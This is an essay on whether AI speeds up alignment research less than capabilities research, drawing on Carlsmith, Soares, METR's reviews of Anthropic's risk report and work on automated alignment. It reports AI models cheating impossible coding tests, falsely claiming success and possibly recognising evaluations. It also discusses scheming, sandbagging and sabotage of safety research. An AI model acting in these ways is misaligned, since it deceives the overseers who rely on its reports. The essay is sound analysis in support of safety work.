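# Is AI safety research harder to speed up than capabilities research, and does the arrival date of advanced AI matter?

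## Two kinds of research and three meanings of "harder"

AI companies now use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. The systems write code, run experiments and suggest changes to how new models learn. Between August and October 2026, a team from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much this helps at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate of the pace is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other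 companies' models are included. Much of the evidence also comes from tasks with clear answers.

Much of the work of making AI safe has no clear answers, so progress on well-defined tasks could double while barely helping that work. Many researchers expect AI to speed up capabilities research before it speeds up safety research. Others think safety research stands to gain more, because it needs less computing power and is short of the kind of labour that AI can supply cheaply.

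### Capabilities research and safety research

Capabilities research is work that makes AI systems able to do more, or to do the same with fewer resources. One example is a training algorithm that reaches the same test score with half the computing power. Another is a set of practice problems that trains a model to finish longer programming jobs. Safety research is work that makes AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. It includes interpretability, in which researchers examine a model's internal computations for signs of deception or other problems, and red teaming, in which they try to provoke a model into misbehaving before anyone relies on it. Much of safety research concerns alignment, which means making an AI system pursue the goals its developers intend.

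Safety and capabilities research overlap. The usual example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the ones they prefer. As alignment research, it was meant to get complicated human preferences into a machine, but it also made models more useful by making them better at following instructions. *The case for a negative alignment tax* cites it against the common assumption that safety always reduces performance (the "alignment tax"). The method made models' outputs less toxic and dangerous, and the leading companies adopted it because they could not have competed without it. *Some background for reasoning about dual-use alignment research* makes the general claim that "alignment is a type of capability", since a very clever system is useless if it does not do what its user wants.

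This overlap makes safety progress hard to measure. *Safetywashing* (2024) compares the scores of dozens of chat models on safety benchmarks with their general capabilities and finds that many of the benchmarks track capabilities closely. A company could raise its score on such a benchmark by training a bigger model and then describe the result as safety research, a problem known as safetywashing. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) had already proposed judging safety methods by how much they improve safety relative to capabilities. Researchers would check whether their method also raises scores on general tests such as ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and would prefer methods that leave those scores roughly unchanged.

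Whether safety research is harder to speed up depends partly on what counts as safety research. Teaching a model to follow instructions has paying customers and good measurements, so if it counts, there is little reason to expect that part to lag. The worry is about the rest, such as finding out whether a model that behaves well in tests would still do so if it had a real opportunity to seize power. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note from a researcher to colleagues on the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, distinguishes getting what you can measure from getting what you want. This distinction is rough, but it fits the dispute better than a list of research topics would.

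### Using each generation of AI to align the next

The relative speed of the two fields matters more because a leading proposal for solving alignment is to have AI do a growing share of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes this plan as a chain of systems. Many copies of the current system, Agent N, work with human researchers on ways to align its successor, Agent N+1, and collect evidence on whether those ways succeed. They use this evidence to form an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely Agent N+1 is to be unsafe. "Unsafe" here means only that the agent covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective, which researchers call scheming. If the estimate is good enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1 to help study Agent N+2, and humans hand over more of the research with each round.

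The chain works only if Agent 0 is trustworthy, because a scheming Agent 0 could sabotage everything after it. The steps must also be small, because Agent N has to do the research that Agent N+1 requires and may not be able to if the gap in capability is large.

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, proposed a version of this plan in the 2022 post *A minimal viable product for alignment*. Leike argued that humans might never solve the whole alignment problem unaided, but could aim to build a minimal viable product, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research on more capable systems. Leike also acknowledged that such a system might be very close to one that speeds up AI research in general. An early commenter on the post considered getting good alignment research out of early AI systems comparably important to doing the research directly.

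A year later, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, with 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, run it at great scale, and solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years. The team no longer exists, but work of this kind continues. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) describes AI systems doing research on ten known alignment failures, all of which public benchmarks or automated auditing tools can measure.

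### A frontier and a range

An older principle underlies the plan, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "differential technological development" in *Existential Risks* (2002). Bostrom argued that the world probably cannot stop a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but that people can influence how fast different technologies arrive, and perhaps in what order. He therefore recommended slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, above all those that reduce the hazards of other technologies. For instance, vaccines should come before engineered pathogens. Applied to AI, the principle favours safety research over capabilities research.

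Differential technological development is harder to apply than it sounds. Bostrom's own list of technologies to promote included superintelligence, because he expected it to help against other dangers such as nanotechnology. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) suspects that few people would now classify it that way, and gives other examples of technologies that well-informed people disagree about whether to call protective or threatening. A missile shield protects a country but may also make it more willing to strike first. The blurred line between safety and capabilities research is a smaller-scale version of the same problem.

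Joe Carlsmith makes the principle more precise in a 2025 series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. Each AI developer has a capability frontier, which is the most powerful system it has built or deployed so far, and a safety range, which extends up to the most powerful system it could build or deploy safely. The aim is to keep the frontier inside the range. Safety progress extends the range, risk evaluation is how the developer finds out where the frontier and the range lie, and capability restraint is the ability to hold the frontier back when the range has not caught up. Carlsmith compares this to exploring a dark cave where some surfaces carry a slime that releases poison gas when touched. The explorers have a weak flashlight for finding the slime and a heat lamp that melts it harmlessly, and they must be willing to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

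Carlsmith acknowledges that this picture is simplified, since capability is not a single scale, safety comes in degrees, and careful developers may exist alongside careless ones. But it shows why the relative speed of the two fields matters. AI labour pushes the frontier outwards, and a more advanced frontier supplies better AI labour, which pushes it faster. The same labour could also extend the safety range. Carlsmith expects the frontier to move beyond that range quickly if capabilities research can run on AI labour while alignment research still depends on humans, at least if alignment is hard and developers do not hold back for long.

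Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot", a period when AI systems are capable enough to improve safety work radically but not yet capable enough to disempower humanity. This period may be very short or may not exist. The leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a long-established AI safety organisation, reject the plan more or less outright. As Carlsmith reads them, they think AI labour will stay unhelpful or unsafe until people make radical progress on alignment, and that this progress would require enhanced human intelligence.

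### Timeline, takeoff period and speedup

A timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI capability will arrive. The takeoff period is the time between the automation of AI research and AI that outperforms top experts at nearly all mental work. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) treats AI research as automated when a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than give up its AI ones, even if it could have the best human team in the world. Forecasters often estimate the timeline and the takeoff together, as in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), but they are different quantities, and a fast takeoff could still follow late automation.

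Speedup is the number of years of progress, at today's pace, that a field makes in one calendar year with AI's help. In practice, people use different baselines. Cotra explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic's safety policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Its threshold is twice that rate, and AI, rather than growth in computing power, has to be a plausible cause of the increase. Lifland and colleagues infer from METR's findings that AI makes progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast as before. They add that this is a much bigger effect than making each employee 1.7 times as productive. Progress also depends on computing power, so it increases by a smaller proportion than staff productivity does.

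An invented example shows how the three terms fit together. Suppose AI research becomes fully automated in January 2028, and that AI better than top experts is then five years of capabilities progress away at today's pace. With a speedup of 5, the takeoff period lasts one year and ends in January 2029. Suppose also that making such a system safe takes another five years of safety progress, and that safety research enjoys the same speedup of 5. Both fields finish together. (A constant speedup is a simplification, since better systems would presumably speed the work up further.)

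### Three ways for safety to be harder

People who call safety research "harder" may have any of three claims in mind, and each one upsets the example differently.

Safety may need more total work. If it requires ten years of progress instead of five, and the speedup stays at 5, the work ends in January 2030, a year after the arrival of the system it was supposed to make safe. Nobody knows the true figure. In the judgement of researchers at Anthropic, writing on the company's Alignment Science Blog, a definitive solution could easily take many years. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* raises the deeper problem that the two fields have no common unit of progress, so five years of progress in safety can't be equated with five years in capabilities. The relevant test is whether researchers can align systems of a given capability before such systems exist.

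Safety work may instead gain less from AI's help. If the requirement is five years, as before, but the speedup of safety research is only 2.5, the work again ends in January 2030. Most of the dispute is about this claim. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that most areas of capabilities research will reach a tenfold speedup before most areas of safety research do. *AI Safety Isn't So Unique* gives two possible reasons, that safety results are harder to check and that alignment may depend more on conceptual breakthroughs, which could be difficult to get from an AI. Steps that must be done in order would also limit the speedup, since a thousand extra researchers cannot start an experiment whose design depends on the result of an unfinished one. Safety research would also gain less if commercial incentives led companies to give most of their AI labour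 to products. However, it needs less computing power, which would help it speed up. The record of automated safety research so far is the most direct evidence on whether safety work gains less from AI, but it is of little use for estimating how much work remains in total.

The remaining claim is that it is harder to know when safety work is finished. With the original numbers, both fields finish in January 2029, but the developer still has to decide whether to deploy and may have no reliable way to tell that the safety work succeeded. Capabilities researchers can usually run a benchmark to check their progress. OpenAI acknowledged the difficulty in a footnote to its 2023 announcement, which said that "solving" alignment included producing evidence that would convince other researchers. The Anthropic researchers doubt that the field will solve the problem adequately in time, and think "it's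 even less likely that we'll know we've succeeded".

This claim rests on the difficulty of checking results. That difficulty also affects speedup, because AI systems learn fastest where they get quick and accurate feedback, but I treat this claim separately from the other two because it leads to a different kind of failure. Bowkis and colleagues contrast a programme that finds no alignment solution with one whose errors go undetected. In the first, the developers know that they have failed and can stop if they are willing to. In the second, they confidently deploy a dangerous system. Extra time helps developers who know their work is unfinished much more than those who wrongly believe they have finished.

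### The same scenario in 2028 and in 2050

Scenarios of advanced AI usually include an arrival date, which can depend heavily on one assumption. In the AI Futures Project's model, one parameter determines whether the length of tasks that AI can complete grows faster than exponentially. Changing it could move the arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). Lifland and colleagues now expect automated AI research in 2027, but a forecast doesn't show what would change if AI arrived later.

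If the version of the example in which safety research finishes a year late took place in 2050 instead of 2028, with the same one-year takeoff and the same speedups, there would be 22 more years of safety research before takeoff. Even at today's pace, that is more than the five or ten years of work the example calls for. But the extra time helps only if people can do the work in advance, on weaker systems. If the essential experiments need AI systems close to the dangerous ones, most of the 22 years will pass before those experiments can start, and developers in 2050 will be in much the same position as developers in 2028.

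## Why safety results are harder to check

How researchers check safety results affects both whether AI can speed up safety research and whether people can do that research long before dangerous systems exist. In capabilities research, a team trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and compares the new score with the old one. An AI agent can repeat this cycle many times without asking a human whether the last attempt worked.

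Safety researchers want to know whether an AI system will do serious harm when it gets a real opportunity. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, nobody can safely create that opportunity and watch what happens, so researchers can run the same cycle only on proxies. They put a model in situations where it has a reason to lie and count the lies. They build "model organisms", systems with a deliberately planted flaw, and check whether a detection method finds it. They also use interpretability tools. Each of these methods can quickly produce a clear number, but someone must then judge what that number implies about a more capable system when the stakes are real.

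Training can also stop a proxy from tracking its target. AI companies publish scores on alignment benchmarks, but Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, warns that outsiders can hardly tell whether training just taught the models to game those benchmarks. Developers can game capabilities benchmarks too, but then customers notice that the model is worse than its scores suggest. Finding out through use that an alignment score was misleading could mean that the model had already done harm. Cotra also complains more broadly that the field has no settled methods for measuring whether powerful AI systems would try to undermine human control.

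### Numbers, experiments and arguments

Some safety research depends more on judgement than the rest. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith distinguishes three kinds of research, from easiest to hardest to evaluate. The easiest is "number-go-up" research, which is common in capabilities work and is judged mainly by whether a precise metric improved. Next is "normal science", such as biology or physics, where people ask whether a hypothesis fits the data and what new predictions it makes. Mathematics belongs here too, because mathematicians have strong methods for checking proofs. The hardest is conceptual research, such as philosophy and futurism, where people can't rely mainly on experiments or proofs and have to think the question through. People have a much weaker record of reaching agreement in these fields.

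On this scale, a good part of alignment research looks manageable. Carlsmith classes much of it as normal science and is fairly optimistic about automating that part. The remaining conceptual work is harder, and would include questions such as whether testing today's models for honesty provides any evidence about a superintelligent one.

Carlsmith proposes using the research that people can check to make the rest easier to check. If AI systems could do experimental alignment research as well as top human experts, a company could run an enormous number of experiments on methods for evaluating research. Some of these methods examine the output, for example by having other AI systems help a person find flaws in a paper, which researchers call scalable oversight. Others examine the process that produced the output. Researchers study how an AI system behaves on tasks whose answers they can check,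 and try to predict its behavior on tasks whose answers they can't. If experiments improve these methods enough, people could hand over conceptual work to AI systems with some justified confidence.

It is unclear how far AI assistance can extend people's ability to evaluate research. Carlsmith doubts that it would enable ordinary crowd workers to evaluate new work in string theory, and human experts could have the same trouble with a superhuman researcher's work. But Carlsmith also thinks that studying AI systems' behaviour can be extremely powerful if the systems are not scheming, even when researchers understand little of what happens inside them.

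Waiting for more capable AI would not remove the problem. Carlsmith expects that any system that could cause humans to lose control could also do alignment research at the level of top experts. The hard part would then be getting the system to do this research safely and recognising when the results are good. Scheming makes both harder. A scheming system might sabotage research, or it might withhold good ideas that it could have produced ("sandbagging"). Even a reviewer who can reliably tell good papers from bad ones cannot prevent sandbagging, because the reviewer only sees the papers the system produces.

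Evaluation problems also slow down capabilities research and most other valuable uses of AI, so companies have a commercial reason to solve them. Carlsmith finds this only partly reassuring, because mistakes in other fields may do less harm, and general solutions may arrive only after AI has already accelerated capabilities research, when much of the time for alignment research is gone.

Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, divides the field by purpose. Empirical research involves designing and running experiments, given some notion of the goal. Conceptual research improves that notion, including how to measure it. Direct alignment work makes a particular AI system more aligned, for instance by auditing its training data or monitoring it during training. This last category is engineering, and Carlsmith's grades have no separate category for it.

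The most useful difference between the two schemes is over who designs the tests. In current practice, the person who invents a measure of deception often also runs the experiments with it, and inventing the measure is often the hardest part. Cotton-Barratt nevertheless counts the invention as conceptual work, because AI could automate the rest of empirical research without automating that step. If that is right, Carlsmith's proposal depends on some sound conceptual work being done first. Automated experimenters can find out which oversight method catches the most planted errors, but someone has to decide whether the planted errors resemble the ones that matter. Humans might be able to do enough of this conceptual work, since one good measure can be used in thousands of experiments, but a bad measure would make all their results misleading.

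Cotton-Barratt thinks empirical alignment research will probably be automated without special effort, because automating it takes nearly the same skills as automating capabilities research. He therefore recommends that people who want to help work on what complements this automation, above all on specifying which numbers the automated experimenters should measure or try to improve.

Direct alignment work aims to produce a better system rather than a finding, but it can also depend on something that is hard to check. In the most ambitious version that Cotton-Barratt describes, an AI system that already cares somewhat about being aligned reflects on each change to itself and steers towards becoming more aligned. This would apply the system's full intelligence to the task, but it would depend on the system starting out close enough to aligned, and people would struggle to be confident of that.

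### How errors get past reviewers

Bowkis and colleagues set scheming aside because it would make safety research untrustworthy in an obvious way, and ask what could go wrong without it. They distinguish crisp tasks, such as proving a theorem or writing the code for an experiment, from fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success. Fuzziness alone does little harm. Few people could define what makes something a picture of a bus, but nearly everyone can recognise one, so their answers make good training data. Hard-to-supervise tasks cause more trouble because they are fuzzy and human judgement on them is systematically flawed. These tasks include deciding what a proxy implies about alignment, combining many uncertain results into one estimate, and choosing which lines of research deserve more resources.

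Every science has tasks like these. Physicists in the 19th century widely believed in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, and gave it up only after Michelson and Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 special theory of relativity. Physics recovered because physicists could keep testing the idea. Fields whose hypotheses are harder to verify, such as psychology, correct themselves less well. Alignment is in a worse position than psychology, because people could discover that a safety assessment was overoptimistic by deploying a misaligned system. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that AI agents must do hard-to-supervise tasks reliably the first time.

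AI will exercise more judgement as automation advances. At first, agents run experiments while humans choose the targets, interpret the results and assemble the overall safety assessment. Even then, a red-teaming agent has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to present its findings. Later, agents would invent the measures and write the assessments, and human researchers would review the work as a funding body does. If an agent then invents a flawed measure, every result that other agents later optimise against it will inherit the flaw.

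The programme can fail through errors in single results. Agents trained on flawed human judgement will repeat the flaws, and the people who trained them will then review their work. Bowkis and colleagues cite two models from the spring of 2026 as evidence that AI systems already misreport their work on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Those failures were easy to detect because the testers knew the tasks were impossible, but reviewers of work on an open research question don't know whether it can be answered.

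Human researchers make mistakes too, so the argument also needs AI mistakes to be harder to spot. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this, three of which apply to individual results:

- **Optimisation pressure.** Training rewards research that looks correct to human judges. It removes the errors that judges notice and leaves the ones they miss.
- **Alien mistakes.** An agent may go wrong in ways that no human would. It might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it. Reviewers don't look for mistakes they have never seen a colleague make.
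- **Arguments that humans cannot evaluate.** A way to align superintelligence may rest on unfamiliar concepts, or on patterns learned from more data than any person could read.

The other two concern how results fit together. Agents that share weights, training data and training methods also share blind spots, probably more than a group of human researchers does. Agents can also produce so much research that nobody can trace how the findings depend on one another, while reviewers come under pressure to read faster.

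The paper argues for these five points but reports no measured error rates. The point about optimisation pressure looks the strongest, since it follows from how developers train the systems, though human academics also learn to write what reviewers like. A company could reduce shared blind spots by having models from different developers check each other's work, to the extent that those models do not all learn the same mistakes from similar data. The point about arguments beyond human understanding is the most speculative, and it matters mainly for the late stages of the plan.

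There are two possible remedies, but neither works yet. Developers could train agents on similar tasks that people can check and hope that the skill carries over. To find out whether it has, they would need to evaluate the agents on the tasks that people cannot evaluate. Developers could also break a hard task into easier pieces. Debate, a form of scalable oversight, does this by having two AI systems argue for opposite conclusions until a human judge has to settle only one disputed step. Bowkis and colleagues object that some of the pieces will still require difficult judgement, and that debate combines its pieces as a chain of deductions, whereas the pieces of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another.

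They also suggest ways to replace some of this argument with data. Researchers could measure how much a given method helps novices check tasks that normally only an expert can check. They could ask agents to continue completed research projects that were not in the agents' training data, since the outcome is already known. Or one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team tries to find them.

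### Ten papers that share an assumption

A research programme can also fail when every result is correct. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that the next AI system is not scheming, but that all assume the same theory of how such systems behave. They give no numbers, but invented ones show how large the effect of a shared assumption can be.

Suppose a developer starts with even odds that a system is safe, and each paper doubles the odds in favour of safety. If the papers are independent, ten of them multiply the odds by 2^10, or 1,024, and the chance that the system is unsafe falls from 50% to about 0.1%.

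Now suppose that, after seeing all ten results, the developer still thinks there is a 20% chance that the shared theory is false, and that the papers are worthless if it is. In that case the developer is back at even odds. The overall chance that the system is unsafe is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 0.1% ≈ 10%,

which is about a hundred times the first estimate. Adding more papers of the same kind barely helps, provided the doubt about the theory stays at 20%:

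| Papers | Chance unsafe if the papers are independent | Chance unsafe with a 20% doubt about a shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 37% |
| 5 | 3% | 12% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 10% |
| 20 | 0.0001% | 10% |

The example makes the extreme assumption that the papers are worthless if the theory is false. If each paper raised the odds of safety by a factor of 1.2 even then, the final figure would be about 3%, nearly thirty times the estimate that assumes independence.

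In the original case, the developer can get the chance that the system is unsafe below 10% only by reducing the doubt about the theory, no matter how many more papers are published. Halving that doubt to 10% would lower the chance to about 5%. This is awkward for automated research, because agents can easily produce more experiments of the same kind, but examining the theory behind them may be conceptual work.

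Real cases are harder still, because the developer has no list of the shared assumptions and their probabilities. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of papers can depend on one another even when no two of them do. The pattern of dependence can also change abruptly. If a new system learned to manipulate its own training, every paper that had treated this as out of scope would fail at once. A developer could keep the dependencies simple by basing the assessment on a few key papers, but would then have to trust whichever agent chose them.

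### Anthropic's risk report under outside review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026), a real assessment of this kind, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings as "low", up from "very low" in February. The rating rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have "strong covert capabilities", that the misalignment Anthropic knows about would cause little expected harm, that safeguards would probably limit the damage from several other kinds of misalignment, and that the company has considered enough of the ways things could go wrong.

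One of the eight claims depends heavily on combining four lines of evidence. Anthropic considers it "very unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has discovered. Experience with earlier models and the company's alignment assessment each suggest that such misalignment is "unlikely". Experiments with adversarially designed training and a review of how the company trained these models each suggest that it is "somewhat unlikely". The conclusion is stronger than any of the four lines supports on its own, which is reasonable if they are largely independent. But Anthropic also lists, as a limitation, that its models may recognise when they are being evaluated more often than it believes. If they do, that one problem could make both the alignment assessment and the experience with earlier models weaker evidence than they appear.

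In October, three METR researchers published an outside check on this part of the assessment, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review, but redacted nothing.

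Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because of the limits of what the models could do, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or its alignment training. They found the report far from adequate as an argument for confidently ruling out misalignment. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples found only in the internal version led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

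The doubt about detection is the most serious of these findings. If a method would produce a rating of "low" whether the risk was low or high, the rating is no evidence that the risk is low. Jurkovic and colleagues accepted Anthropic's conclusion largely because its models' capabilities were still limited, and that reason will weaken as models improve. A company with more capable models would have to rely on evidence about alignment and safeguards, which the reviewers found inadequate.

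In an earlier review about capabilities, METR (2026) similarly accepted a conclusion but criticized the evidence for it. Anthropic had concluded in February that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6 or a weaker model causing a catastrophe by automating research, based partly on a survey of how its employees used the model. METR found the survey too small and its questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but accepted it because more evidence had come in since the model's release, including METR's own tests and the lack of any public report that the model had automated a key field.

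Time after release helps in judging a model's capabilities because people would have noticed a model that could automate a whole field of research. It helps less in detecting misalignment because a model waiting for a good opportunity to act against its developers would leave the same uneventful record as an aligned one.

### Is capability becoming hard to measure too?

The difference between the two fields is smaller than it was a few years ago, because capability tests are becoming less informative. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, but would have needed more and harder tasks to establish an upper limit on what the model could do. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) had concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder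 to measure.

METR saw extensive confidential evidence when it assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic, but even this access didn't settle the question. Much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations remained very uncertain about it. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

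Some people expect this trend to narrow the gap between the fields. One commenter, responding to a forecast of which research areas AI will speed up first, argued that nearly all capabilities research tries to get more capability for a given cost, and so has to measure capability. Once AI systems can do most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to evaluate a new one is to give it longer tasks, and each round of improvement then has to wait for the results. Researchers can work on speeding up the evaluation, or find a proxy for capability that is easier to measure.

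The commenter allowed for two exceptions. Researchers trying to make training or operation cheaper hold capability constant, so they don't need to measure it. Researchers working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text, already have a good proxy that is easy to measure, which is how well the model predicts text. Elsewhere, the commenter expected the problem to grow. Safety researchers, by contrast, could never use the long test. The natural way to find out whether a well-behaved system is aligned or only waiting for a chance to seize power would be to let it gain enough power to take over and see what it does. They have always had to use proxies instead, and many of those are quick to measure.

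This is a good reason to doubt that slow feedback will hold safety research back more than capabilities research, but it doesn't show that the feedback is equally informative in both fields. A month-long test of a month-long task is slow, but it measures what the developer wants to know. Researchers can test honesty quickly in an artificial situation, but they still have to judge how much the result bears on a takeover attempt. Quick proxies could therefore greatly speed up safety research while doing little to help anyone know when the work is finished. The forecaster, who had heard the objection, still considered feedback quality the main reason to expect capabilities research to speed up first.

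A reader of Carlsmith's essay took the same point deeper, arguing that, regardless of benchmarks, people can ultimately check capabilities against objective facts such as AI revenue and, later, the world's output of chips and electricity. Alignment can be checked only against human judgement, which may be faulty. Capabilities researchers can also recover from a failure and try again, while alignment researchers may not be able to. The reader inferred that capabilities research might be inherently easier to automate, in which case no amount of effort on automating alignment research would remove the disadvantage, and society would need norms or laws to slow capabilities research down. Carlsmith broadly agreed.

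The comparison with revenue slightly understates what safety researchers can learn from how AI systems behave in the real world. AI systems misbehave in public, and Cotra reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed part of their training after a series of such incidents in 2026. Current models also often state their intentions in their written reasoning or deceive people clumsily, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, so researchers can test their methods on real misconduct. Researchers get the most feedback from systems that misbehave before they can do irreparable damage and the least from systems capable enough to hide what they are doing, which are the ones a safety assessment most needs to cover.

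Worse measurement of capabilities harms safety research more than capabilities research, because safety assessments depend on those measurements. Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was low mainly because of what the models could not do. If evaluators can no longer establish what a model cannot do, capabilities researchers lose some precision in steering their work, while safety researchers lose their best current evidence that a system is safe to use.

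## Research steps that cannot be done in parallel

Some steps in safety research depend on the results of earlier ones, so researchers would have to do them in order even if they could check every result instantly. Serial time is the calendar time that such a chain of steps takes, however many people or copies of an AI model work on it. If safety research has longer chains than capabilities research, it will gain less from AI labour.

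### Soares's toy model

Nate Soares, one of the leaders of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made this argument in 2022 with invented numbers. Suppose that aligning an advanced AI system takes 1,000 person-years of research. Of these, 900 can be split into five-year pieces, so 180 people could finish that part in five years. More realistically, Soares added, it would take 1,800 people ten years, with a tenth of them doing the job correctly half the time. The other 100 person-years consist of four parts that each take at least 25 years. Even if people work on all four at the same time, the whole project takes at least 25 years.

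If advanced AI is 26 years away, the project finishes a year before it arrives. If some researchers complete all 900 person-years of the divisible work but in doing so bring advanced AI two years closer, it arrives after 24 years. Each of the four long parts still needs another year at that point, so the project fails even though 99.6% of the work is done.

Soares was answering researchers who defended work that advanced capabilities by saying that it advanced alignment even more. In the toy model this is a bad trade, because progress on divisible work was not what limited the project. But losing two years makes the project fail only because AI was due just after the 25-year minimum. If AI were 40 years away, the loss would do no harm, and if it were 10 years away, the project would fail anyway. For someone unsure of the arrival date, losing two years lowers the project's chance of success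 by the probability that AI would otherwise have arrived between 25 and 27 years from now.

Soares's reasons for believing that the long parts exist are mostly historical. Scientific fields often form around concepts that are slightly wrong. A new generation learns them, becomes skilled enough to see what is wrong, and is young enough to try something else. Soares sees this pattern in the history of mathematical analysis and quantum physics, and doubts that a field could go through it three times in five years, however large it became. He expects the work of observing AI systems' behaviour to be much easier to divide, since many people can do it at once. His long parts therefore correspond roughly to what Carlsmith calls conceptual research, which is also the hardest kind to check.

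### Do alignment researchers "stack"?

In a companion argument, Soares claimed that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that a team four times as large wouldn't finish in about a quarter of the time. Leading researchers such as Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano and Vanessa Kosoy each follow their own programme, he argued, and a new leader doesn't speed up the others. Soares guessed that collaborators and support staff could make one of these people about twice as fast. He had tried several ways of getting leaders to work in the same direction, and had failed. In his crude model, every leader would succeed, but only after 30 years on their own path, so recruiting more leaders wouldn't bring the finishing date forward.

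One reader rightly objected that no large, complex project speeds up in proportion to its staff. A million people, for example, could not build a nuclear power plant a thousand times faster than a thousand people could. But this applies to capabilities research too, so it is weak evidence about which field scales worse.

Other readers questioned the fixed 30 years. Most research directions probably lead nowhere, so more researchers make it likelier that somebody has picked a good one. The time to success may also vary a lot. Suppose it is random, with an average of 30 years and the same chance of success in every year. The first of n independent researchers then succeeds after 30/n years on average, exactly as if they had stacked perfectly. Another reader saw the limit of this reply, which is that every attempt may need some minimum time. If the minimum is 10 years (an invented figure), followed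 by a random wait that averages 20, the first success comes after 10 + 20/n years on average:

| Independent attempts | Always 30 years | Random, averaging 30 years | 10 years plus a random wait averaging 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 years | 30 years | 30 years |
| 10 | 30 years | 3 years | 12 years |
| 100 | 30 years | 0.3 years | 10.2 years |

That researchers work separately doesn't show that alignment needs decades. The time needed depends on the minimum time for a successful attempt, which we can't infer from Soares's observations about who works with whom. This objection is weaker for AI researchers than for human ones, because it assumes that the attempts are independent. A hundred copies of one model may share the blind spots that Bowkis and colleagues describe and all try much the same thing.

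Another objection was that capabilities research may also have long serial parts. If so, a researcher who contributes only to the divisible parts of both fields wouldn't make advanced AI arrive sooner. *Roadmap to a Roadmap* (2020), which is about how people could tell that a crash programme would be enough to build human-level AI, treats long serial parts as a real possibility. When researchers have to solve known sub-problems in sequence, extra money speeds up the work less, and sub-problems with slow feedback limit the pace of the whole project.

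One reader of Soares noted that engineering is usually much easier to divide than mathematics or theory, as rapid technical progress in wartime suggests. The reply was that alignment is not yet an engineering problem, because researchers first have to work out how to do it even in principle, after which many engineers could work in parallel. If this is right, the serial part of safety research comes early, while capabilities researchers already have methods to scale up and refine. However, this argument depends on the current state of the field, which a good theory of alignment would change.

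### Speeding up both fields together

In the podcast interview *Paul Christiano on whether we should leave a helpful message* (Wiblin and Harris, 2019), Wiblin asked Christiano, then at OpenAI, whether people should be happy if all AI progress, in both safety and capabilities, went 20% faster. Christiano thought it would matter little for alignment, since everything would just happen sooner. He expected side effects, such as less time for political change before powerful AI arrived, but found it hard to say whether they would be good or bad. He thought the main benefit of faster progress would be to the welfare of people and animals over the next century.

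Christiano's conclusion follows if both fields speed up by 20%. In Soares's model they can't both do so, because the four long parts take 25 years however fast the rest goes. Christiano did not discuss whether researchers could do alignment work in parallel, so the interview contains no direct answer to Soares. He conceded that attracting many more people to machine learning would leave "less time to think about the alignment problem", but thought this would be worthwhile if half of them cared about the long-term future.

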